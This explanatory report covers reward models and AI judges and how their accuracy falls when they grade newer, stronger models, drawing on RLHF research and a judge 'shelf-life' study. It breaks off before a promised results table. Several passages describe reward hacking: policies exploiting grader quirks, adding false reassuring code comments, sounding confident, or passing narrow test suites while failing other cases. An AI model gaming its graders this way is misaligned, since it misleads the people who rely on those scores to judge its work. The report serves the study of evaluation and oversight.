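# Reward Models and AI Judges Grading More Capable Successor Models

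## What do reward models and AI judges do, and how can they go out of date?

Reward models and AI judges automatically grade the output of language models. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for a better answer. An AI judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and gives a verdict in words, either because a prompt tells it to or because its developers trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on examples of good judging. The language model being graded is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation (here, a prompt) to an action (here, an answer).

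Developers use graders because human readers are slow and expensive, and because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the underlying idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) trains an agent to achieve it. They listed as one advantage that a developer could later plug a more capable agent into the same setup. This convenience also creates the difficulty, because developers build a grader on the answers of one generation of models, meaning one release or one training round within a release, and then use it to grade the next.

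### From preferences to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, explains this choice by the common intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the "chosen" one is just less wrong. Training a reward model on pairs of middling answers trains it to tell poor answers from middling ones, but not good answers from excellent ones.

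To turn such labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of contests. It gives every contestant a hidden strength p, always positive, and sets the probability that contestant 1 beats contestant 2 at p1/(p1 + p2). A contestant of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Because a neural network can put out negative numbers as well as positive ones, Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the score and may take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r1) then gives the usual form:

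P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1))

Suppose a reward model gives answer 1 a score of 2.3 and answer 2 a score of 1.2. The difference is 1.1, so the predicted probability that answer 1 is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)), or about 75%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. In training, the developer runs it on both answers in a pair and computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the two scores imply for the answer people chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.29 if people chose answer 1 and about 1.39 if they chose answer 2, and the larger penalty makes training shift the scores further.

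A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a 4 from last year's model is not equivalent to a 4 from this year's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set their reward model's zero at the average score of answers written by their human labellers. Training also doesn't tie together the scores of answers to different prompts, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

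The contest formula may also be a poor fit for text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it was originally used to match players in games, and that in preference data only a few answers are ever compared with each other. A chess player earns a rating by playing many opponents, but an answer typically appears in only a handful of comparisons. The answers a reward model later has to score appeared in none, so nearly all of its scoring is extrapolation from the text it trained on.

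A developer can set up an AI judge by prompting alone, without any preference pairs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, its prompt also includes a reference solution. The number of pairings grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues expect its scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. A developer can also train a judge on preference pairs, which makes the distinction between AI judges and reward models less clear.

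### Where graders work

The best-known use of graders is to provide training rewards. The policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders also act as filters. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* describes a method in which a developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the first goes into the training set. Some developers instead keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, which requires comparing scores between prompts, and Bradley–Terry training only loosely constrains how those scores compare. Best-of-N sampling uses the same scoring step without any training. When a user asks a question, the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

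AI judges are often used to score benchmarks. MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Most have no single correct answer that a program could look up, so a strong language model grades the responses. *Think-J*, by Huang, He and colleagues, gives evaluation and reward modelling as the reasons AI judges matter. In practice these roles overlap, because developers also use judges to label preference pairs for training the next model.

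An error in a benchmark scorer gives a wrong measure of how good a policy is, whereas an error in a training reward changes the policy itself.

### One turn of the training cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) joins these parts. The canonical recipe, according to Lambert's RLHF Book, is the one OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a language model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model was the starting policy for the RLHF cycle.

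In the collection step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and a person ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, because a single ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Next, the developers train the reward model on those pairs. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score.

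Left alone, this last step can push the policy into strange territory, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference policy, normally the one from which reinforcement learning started. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. If training has made an answer eight times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that the penalty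 is largest when the new policy favours answers that the reference model would almost never produce.

A new generation of model enters the cycle at two points. The first is after reinforcement learning, because the resulting policy's answers differ from those the labellers ranked. Ouyang and colleagues write that a developer can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time (iterated RLHF), although most of their own comparisons came from the policies they had before reinforcement learning. The second and larger change comes with a new release, when a developer starts from a new base model and carries over the old reward model, the old preference pairs or both. The KL penalty doesn't limit this change, because it measures distance from the reference policy, which is now the new model. That model's answers may be far from anything in the old pairs even before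 reinforcement learning begins.

The grader does not have to be frozen while the agent trains. In the 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues, the reward model and the agent trained concurrently, with the user giving feedback throughout. Freezing the grader came later, as a way to save resources.

### Three ways for an old grader to fail

A grader may go out of date because the answers it scores are unlike its training data, a problem machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. A new model may write longer answers, lay them out differently or reason aloud before it concludes. These changes need not make the answers harder for a person to judge, but a reward model's scores depend on patterns in the text it trained on, and Lambert stresses that different models write with different patterns. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan and colleagues, 2024) proposes trained AI judges as a more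 robust alternative to ordinary reward models, which have this weakness. The direct remedy is on-policy data, meaning new preference pairs whose answers come from the current policy or a close relative of it.

A grader may also be unable to check the work, even when the work looks familiar. Reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption openly and give an exception. When the whole answer is "yes" or "no", grading it takes as much knowledge as giving it, unless the grader can also ask for an explanation. Zheng and colleagues warn that even a judge that would get a sum right on its own can mark it wrongly, because the answers it is grading can mislead it.

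Developers sometimes choose a reward model that is smaller than the policy it grades. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. More preference pairs will not close a capability gap if the people labelling them cannot see the mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this as a fundamental limit, which better practice within RLHF can ease but not remove. A more capable grader helps, as does giving the existing grader assistance. Leike and colleagues proposed that an agent from one round help the user evaluate the agent in the next. A more hopeful possibility is that a strong model trained on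 a weak grader's labels can outperform the grader, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

The remaining way to fail comes from training the policy to score well on this grader. The grader's score is a proxy reward, and the true quality it should track is the gold reward. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 5 and a score of 5, while another has a true quality of 3 but, because of a quirk in the grader, a score of 6. Any procedure that selects for high scores will choose the worse answer. The stronger the selection, the more such answers turn up, and past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and a clutter of special characters as extreme signs of it. Milder cases are harder to spot. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model learns from what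 people approve of, which is not always what is good, so training can reward an answer for sounding confident.

Overoptimisation can happen even when the grader is as capable as the policy, because the grader will still have quirks and the policy will still learn to exploit them. The remedies are to optimise less, by using a larger KL penalty or stopping earlier, and to fix the grader by adding the answers it misgraded to its training data with correct labels.

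These problems can occur together. For example, a reward model from last year might score code from this year's model. The new code comes in long patches spread over many files, while the reward model was trained on pairs of short functions. The code also contains a timing bug that the reward model could not trace even in a short function. After weeks of reinforcement learning, the code is full of comments claiming that every edge case is covered, because such comments raised the score. Training on new pairs would help the reward model judge long patches, but it would not help with the bug if the labellers missed it too. A stronger reward model might catch the bug and still overrate reassuring comments. A developer who sees only that the grader has got worse does not yet know whether to collect new pairs or use a stronger reward model.

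### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some tasks largely avoid this problem. A unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected one, gives the same result whichever model wrote the code. So does checking an answer against the known result of a sum. Neither check depends on the style of the answer or needs to be as capable as the policy, because someone has already determined the correct result. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term Lambert and his co-workers coined in 2024. The same checks can produce preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. An AI judge gets part of the benefit from reference-guided grading, where it only has to compare an answer with the solution in its prompt.

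Overoptimisation can happen even on checkable tasks. A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, so with enough training against it, a policy can end up writing code that passes those cases and fails on others. A check on the final result also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Much of what people ask for has no such check. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT, about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

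## How much accuracy does a grader lose on a newer model's answers?

The most direct measurement comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained AI judges on older language models' answers and then had them grade newer models' answers. On olympiad-style mathematics, the judges lost between 1 and 6 percentage points of accuracy, and training them on the newer answers instead gained up to 7.6 points. The gain can exceed the loss because newer answers are less familiar to the judge and may also be harder or easier to grade, regardless of its training.

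### The shelf-life experiment

Singh and colleagues chose questions with known answers so they could check a judge's verdicts without human raters. The questions came from DeepScaleR, which holds about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which holds about 12,000 multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, in fields such as law, psychology and the sciences. Nine open-weight models answered each question 20 times.

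The nine models fell into two groups. On DeepScaleR, the four weak models, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, each got between 17% and 26% of their answers right. The five strong models, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, each got between 42% and 50% right. The strong models are newer or larger, so they represent successors to the weak models, which represent the models a developer has when building a judge.

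Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question, both from the same model. If the answers came from two different models, a judge could learn to recognise the better model's style and pick its answer without following the reasoning. The weak and strong test sets cover the same questions. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model, because earlier research had found that models favour their own text.

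Singh and colleagues built their judges from three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B (8B means 8 billion parameters). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote sample judgments with explanations, and the researchers used the known answers to sort these into right and wrong. They then trained judges with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the right judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair of answers and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one. The third recipe combines SFT and DPO. For each base model and recipe, they trained an "old" judge on pairs of weak models' answers and then, starting again from the same base model, a "retrained" judge on pairs from strong models.

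Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and earned credit only if it picked the correct answer both times. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score zero.

### Loss and recovery

In the paper's notation, Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy on strong models' answers of a judge trained on weak models' answers, and the other combinations follow the same pattern. Two differences measure the loss and what a developer can get back:

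FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is negative when the old judge does worse on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. RefreshAdvantage compares the old and retrained judges on the same strong answers. The table gives the DeepScaleR accuracies, in per cent, on questions the judges had not trained on, and the two differences calculated from these accuracies.

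| Judge | Old judge, weak answers | Old judge, strong answers | Retrained judge, strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.06 | 41.91 | 42.21 | −4.15 | +0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.41 | 33.94 | 40.91 | −5.47 | +6.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | 58.47 | 55.29 | 59.27 | −3.18 | +3.98 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.93 | 41.91 | 43.90 | −4.02 | +1.99 |
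| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.41 | 54.86 | 59.15 | −1.55 | +4.29 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | 56.72 | 53.26 | 60.86 | −3.46 | +7.60 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.49 | 46.57 | 47.70 | −0.92 | +1.13 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.56 | 65.36 | 69.73 | −3.20 | +4.37 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | 71.41 | 65.21 | 71.14 | −6.20 | +5.93 |

Every FutureProof value is negative, averaging −3.6 points, and every RefreshAdvantage is positive, averaging 4.1 points. Retraining gained at most 2 points with SFT and at least 4 with either recipe that used DPO. Ministral-8B with the combined recipe had the largest gain, 7.60 points. The paper's main text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but that judge gained 4.37 points according to the accuracies in the appendix.

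Each test set holds 2,500 pairs, so chance can easily move an accuracy by a percentage point, and the smallest loss in the table may be noise. The consistent direction of the differences across rows is better evidence than any single row. The training method also mattered far more than the age of the training answers. On strong answers, a Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on old answers scored 65%, while one trained with SFT on up-to-date answers scored 48%.

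The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the results cover Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that a judge loses accuracy more slowly on knowledge questions than on long chains of mathematical reasoning. Developers therefore can't apply the mathematics figures to other subjects.

The experiment leaves out several conditions that a developer of a large model would face. The generators had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the judges had at most 24 billion, and every question had a checkable answer. Each pair needed one right and one wrong answer, so the researchers dropped questions on which a model's 20 attempts all succeeded or all failed. Because the weak and strong sets had to cover the same questions, this also removed every problem that only the strong models could solve,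 where a capability gap would show most. Nobody had trained the strong models to score well with these judges, and such training adds errors of its own.

### Harder answers or an outdated judge?

FutureProof compares one judge's accuracy on two different sets of answers, so a negative value does not show that the judge is out of date. The strong models' answers might simply be harder to judge. Adding and subtracting Acc_strong(J_strong) separates the two effects:

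FutureProof = [Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)] − RefreshAdvantage

The bracketed term compares two judges that each grade the kind of answer they were trained on, so neither is out of date. It is negative if strong answers are harder to judge even with suitable training. RefreshAdvantage is the part of the accuracy loss that retraining would recover.

Two rows of the table show why the split matters, because a developer would probably treat their losses as the same problem. The Llama-3.1-8B judge trained with SFT lost 4.15 points, and the Ministral-8B judge trained with the combined recipe lost 3.46. The Llama judge's loss splits into −3.85 − 0.30, so almost all of it remains after retraining. The Ministral judge's loss splits into 4.14 − 7.60, so retraining recovers all of it and adds about 4 points, because the up-to-date judge did better on strong answers than the old one did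 on weak ones.

Averaged over all nine judges, the bracket is +0.5 and RefreshAdvantage is 4.1, so by this calculation the entire loss comes from outdated training. But for judges trained with SFT alone, the averages are −1.9 and 1.1, so greater difficulty accounts for most of the loss. For those trained with DPO or the combined recipe, the averages are +1.7 and 5.5.

The bracket is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it also depends on how much a judge learns from each set of training answers. The three base models provide a check because they had no judge training that could go out of date. All three scored lower on strong answers than on weak ones: Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.8% to 27.8%, Ministral-8B from 33.8% to 29.1% and Mistral-24B from 40.8% to 38.0%. Their average drop of 3.5 points is almost the same as the old judges' drop. Strong answers therefore seem harder for an untrained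 judge, and training on them makes up the difference.

The paper also reports a measure for the reverse direction, CompatibilityShift. It is Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong), the change in accuracy when a judge retrained on strong models' answers grades weak models' answers instead. Accuracy fell in eight of nine cases, by 1.3 to 3.4 points, and the average change over all nine was −1.6 points. If strong answers were harder to grade and familiarity didn't matter, accuracy should have risen.

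The two averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity. Suppose that unfamiliar answers lower a judge's accuracy by u points, and that strong answers lower any judge's accuracy by d points compared with weak ones. An old judge facing strong answers loses both, so u + d = 3.6. A retrained judge facing weak answers loses u but gains d, so u − d = 1.6. Then u = 2.6 and d = 1.0, so unfamiliarity accounts for roughly 70% of the old judge's average loss. This assumes that unfamiliarity lowers accuracy equally whether a judge moves from weak to strong answers or back, which nobody has established.

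Research on judges that work from a prompt alone gives a reason to expect d to be positive. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 judges marked the answers of 15 generators as right or wrong. With more capable generators, the judges accepted nearly all of the correct answers but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Strong generators made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, than weak ones did. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests step-by-step checking of solutions to olympiad and other competition mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three models tested, and all three caught errors in Sonnet 4's solutions more easily than errors in the others' solutions.

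### Old answers, extra training and new questions

A developer who replaces a judge may still need to grade older models, for instance to keep a leaderboard comparable. Singh and colleagues define BackCompatibility as the retrained judge's accuracy on the weaker model's answers minus the old judge's. On DeepScaleR it ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points and averaged −1.1, while retraining gained 4.1 points on the stronger model's answers. On MMLU-Pro it ranged from −0.2 to +1.4. A retrained judge can therefore replace the old one with little loss of accuracy on older models' answers, at least between generations this close together.

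Continuing to train an old judge takes less computing than retraining from the base model. To test this option, the researchers gave the old DPO judges one more pass of training on strong models' answers, about 1,000 steps after the original 2,800. The reported accuracies don't support their conclusion that this removes most of the advantage of retraining for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. On strong answers, the Ministral-8B judge stayed at 54.8%, against 59.2% for a retrained judge. Mistral-24B rose from 65.4% to 66.1%, against 69.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 33.9% to 37.2%, but was still well below the retrained judge's 40.9%. With a different setting of one DPO parameter, the extra training lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy to 62.4%.

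FutureProof nevertheless improved for all three, reaching −0.4 for Ministral-8B and −0.8 for Mistral-24B. Most of the improvement in these two came from a drop in accuracy on the weak models' answers, of 1.1 and 1.7 points respectively. Because falling accuracy on old answers closes the gap as much as rising accuracy on new ones, a developer who tracks only the difference could mistake a judge that has got worse for one that has adapted.

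The judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new answers. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on fresh answers to questions from its training set and to questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 DeepScaleR comparisons. The average difference was 4.9 points. The largest was 10.2 points, for the retrained Mistral-24B judge with the combined recipe, which scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. The unseen questions were no harder, since the untrained Mistral-24B scored 37.7% on strong answers to the seen questions and 38.0% on strong answers to the unseen ones. The judges had probably learned some of the correct results during training.

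The accuracy losses from stronger answers and unfamiliar questions add up. The old Mistral-24B judge with the combined recipe scored 76.9% on weak answers to familiar questions and 65.2% on strong answers to unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions, then uses it on a new model with a new benchmark, could see a drop of this size and wrongly blame all of it on the new model.

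### Earlier tests with reward models

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reported similar evidence for reward models in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a small, publicly released reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. Then they machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, German and Spanish, assuming that the better summary stays better in translation.

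The reward model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers, and 64.4% with both translated. Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. This fits the grader's training, in which it compared answers to the same prompt, so only the answers differed. Translation is a crude substitute for a newer model, however, because a newer model normally writes in the same language and differs in content.

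LeVine and colleagues also measured whether the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model that is 80% confident in its choices should be right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points in English and 20 points with translated answers. The researchers then varied the amount of shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the answers. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too and the gap shrank. If the pattern holds for real models, a moderately different successor is riskier than a very different one, because the reward model's confidence is a worse guide to its accuracy.

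They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, using a quantity called the energy score:

energy = −log( exp(r1) + exp(r2) )

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two answers. For scores of 2.3 and 1.2 the energy is about −2.6, and it rises as both scores fall. The idea is that answers unlike any in the training data tend to get low scores, and so have high energy. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the detector ranked them correctly 73% of the time when only the answers had changed, 63% when only the prompts had, and 77% when both had. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector is too weak to flag individual answers reliably. One likely reason is that the energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which training on preference pairs does not determine.

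How much accuracy a grader loses when the wording changes also depends on its design. An explicit reward model, the usual design, adds a scoring layer to a language model, whereas an implicit one derives its score from the probability the language model gives to the exact words of the answer. In a controlled experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), explicit reward models kept perfect accuracy when researchers paraphrased the answers, while implicit ones became extremely inaccurate. The paraphrases kept the meaning, so unfamiliar wording alone caused the failure.

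### When the two answers are close

Every pair in the shelf-life experiment contains a right and a wrong answer. Ordinary preference pairs often contain two answers of similar quality, and graders do much worse on those. Meta measured this in 2023, when it built its Llama 2 chat models. Its labellers chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

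Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. On safety pairs, the safety model agreed with the labellers 94% of the time when one answer was significantly better, 76% and 66% at the two levels in between, and 55% when the difference was negligible. The helpfulness model's figures on helpfulness pairs were 81%, 68%, 61% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A grader's measured accuracy can therefore fall when a larger share of pairs are close, even if the grader hasn't changed and the writing is familiar. For example, a reward model that scores 81% on pairs with a clear difference and 55% on pairs with a negligible one would have an overall accuracy of 68% if half the pairs were clear, but about 60% if a fifth were. That 8-point fall is larger than any FutureProof loss in the DeepScaleR table, and retraining on newer answers would not undo it, because the labels on negligible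 pairs are close to random. Meta argued that accuracy on clear differences matters most for improving the policy, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal answers does little harm. That argument is weaker once most of the remaining improvements are small.

Stronger models may give answers that are closer in quality. Meta collected preferences in 14 weekly batches, sampling answers from improving versions of its model, and the share of answer pairs with negligible differences rose sharply while the share with significant differences fell. Meta attributed this to the better models. But over the same weeks it also asked for harder prompts and added more labellers, so the batches differ in more than answer quality.

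People's standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes that picked a winner fell correspondingly, while the share of ties stayed the same. Someone counting only how often voters picked a winner could have wrongly concluded that the two models were converging. The steady share of ties suggests that Meta's trend was more than a shift in its labellers' standards, although Meta's four-step scale differs from the buttons on Chatbot Arena.

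It also takes more votes to find out which of two closely matched models is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that detecting a real difference takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. That is about 29 votes if one model wins 80% of comparisons and about 731 if it wins 56%. Lee found that 41% of the model pairs on a code-comparison platform were within 10 points of an even split. These figures describe how closely matched different models are. They are only weak evidence about the gap between two answers from the same model, and those are the answers a reward model grades during training.

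This gap probably does not shrink steadily as models improve. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 0.32 at p = 0.2, peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5, and falls to about 0.1 at p = 0.95. A model moving from the weak group to the strong group on DeepScaleR would therefore produce more pairs with a clear difference, and such pairs would become scarce only once it got most questions right.

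Figures from Singh and colleagues are evidence of closer answers on one set of checkable questions, MMLU-Pro, where the models were more often correct. Qwen-2-7B gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 79% of those questions, while the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B did so on 34%. On DeepScaleR, however, the average share of questions with mixed answers was higher for the strong models than for the weak ones. For open-ended requests such as writing or advice, a test would need the same labellers to compare pairs from successive generations on the same prompts, and neither Meta's batches nor the Chatbot Arena votes provide that.

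## Can a less capable judge recognise better work?

A judge that is less capable than the models it grades can often tell which model is stronger, but it is much worse at spotting a wrong answer. It can rank models partly because some work is easier to check than to produce. Comparing two models also pools hundreds of verdicts, so many mistakes cancel out, whereas a grade on one answer depends on a single verdict.

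### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand can take 24 trial divisions, one for each prime number up to 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication, so a judge that could not have found the factors can still confirm them. Similarly, a small program can check a formal proof it could never have found, because the author writes every step in a strict notation and the program only has to check that each step follows. When code comes with thorough tests, the judge only has to run them.

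In these cases the answer includes its own evidence. Without that evidence, checking the answer can take as much work as producing it. Given only the claim that a number is prime, a judge that knows only division has to try dividing it by every prime up to its square root.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than formal ones. Following a step is usually easier than thinking of it, but the judge has to follow every step. If it assesses each step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will check a 40-step proof without a mistake only about 45% of the time. If a more capable model writes longer proofs, its work therefore becomes harder to check even if the individual steps don't.

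A judge may be unable to check a bare factual claim from the answer alone. If an answer gives the year a minor treaty took effect and the judge doesn't know it, the judge can only go by whether the year sounds plausible. Long reports contain many such claims, and they also leave things out. A judge won't notice that a market analysis ignores the largest competitor unless it knows that the competitor exists.

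A judge may also fail to make a check well within its ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, gives an example from quantum physics. Two models correctly gave the possible energies of a simple system, but the more capable one, GLM-5.2, added a derivation claiming that the squares of +1 and −1 sum to 1, when they sum to 2. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, compared the answers in both orders and preferred GLM-5.2's each time because of its rigour. It also scored the two answers separately, and none of its four verdicts mentioned the mistake.

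### Does a good answerer make a good judge?

Researchers disagree about whether skill at answering questions carries over to judging other models' answers. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two conflicting results. Tan and colleagues, who built the judge benchmark JudgeBench, reported a strong correlation between the two skills, whereas Zeng and colleagues argued that a model can have one without the other. Both groups compared scores on whole datasets.

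Lin and colleagues also looked at individual questions. Eleven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, first answered questions from 21 sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended dialogue. Each model then judged whether answers from Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B were correct. Most of the judges were stronger than the models they marked, so the experiment shows how judging depends on knowledge but does not directly test a weak judge.

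Models that were better at answering questions were also better at judging answers. Each model also judged better on questions it had answered correctly itself. The researchers measured judging with an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's approved answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers it approved. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on those it had got wrong.

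The scoring method could produce most of this gap, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a judge needs to know the answer. A judge that approved every answer without reading it would have an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of answers that are correct. Questions the judge gets wrong are usually hard for other models too. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct on questions the judge can do, and 20% on questions it can't. A judge that approved everything would then score 89% and 33%, the same as Llama 3.1 405B. The real judges also approved too many answers, and on MMLU-Pro the share they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest F1 score on questions it had got wrong, at 55%, as one would expect if a weak judge misses many easy questions that other models get right.

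Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a judge answered a question correctly and whether it correctly judged another model's answer to that question, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. They concluded that judging ability is largely independent of answering ability, and warned that the best model on a question-answering benchmark may not be a reliable judge.

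"Largely independent" is probably too strong a description of a correlation of 0.28. A correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can only reach 1 if both happen equally often. If a judge answers 60% of questions correctly and marks 80% of answers correctly, the highest possible correlation is about 0.61, so 0.28 is nearly half the maximum. Stronger models do tend to judge better, which helps a developer choose between judges. The evidence is less encouraging for a developer who has already chosen a judge and needs to know whether its verdicts are reliable on the questions it can answer.

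Some of the strongest judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3, scored only about 60% when judging another model's wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judges themselves had answered correctly. This fits the earlier finding that judges approve nearly all of a strong model's correct answers but also many of its wrong ones.

### Ranking models stronger than the judge

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests judges on later models more directly. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so their scores no longer separate them. The researchers asked whether a judge could still tell the models apart by reading how they solved the questions.

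The researchers divided model releases into half-years and predicted the capabilities of 16 models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. For each prediction, they used seven or eight models from the preceding half-year as references. From the three strongest references, they chose as judge the one that best predicted the capabilities of the other references. The judge read correct answers to up to 100 questions in each of four fields, using only questions that all three of the strongest references had answered correctly. It saw two answers at a time, including any visible reasoning and tool use, and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed. They measured the models' actual capabilities on harder questions that the judge never saw.

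To turn verdicts into a capability estimate, the researchers used a formula related to the Bradley–Terry model:

ℓ = log( (w + 1) / (n − w + 1) )

estimated capability = θ_ref + ℓ / k

Here w is the number of times the judge preferred the new model to a reference model in n comparisons, and θ_ref is the reference's known capability. The constant k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in capability, and the researchers estimated it from comparisons between pairs of references. If the judge prefers the new model in 15 of 20 comparisons, ℓ is log(16/6), or about 0.98. If k is 1.2 and θ_ref is 0.5, the estimate for the new model is then about 1.3. The final prediction averages such estimates over all references and benchmarks and pulls the result slightly towards the references' average.

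The table gives the mean squared errors of the judge's predictions and of two alternatives. In absolute scoring, the judge rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10. The baseline assigned each new model the average capability of the references.

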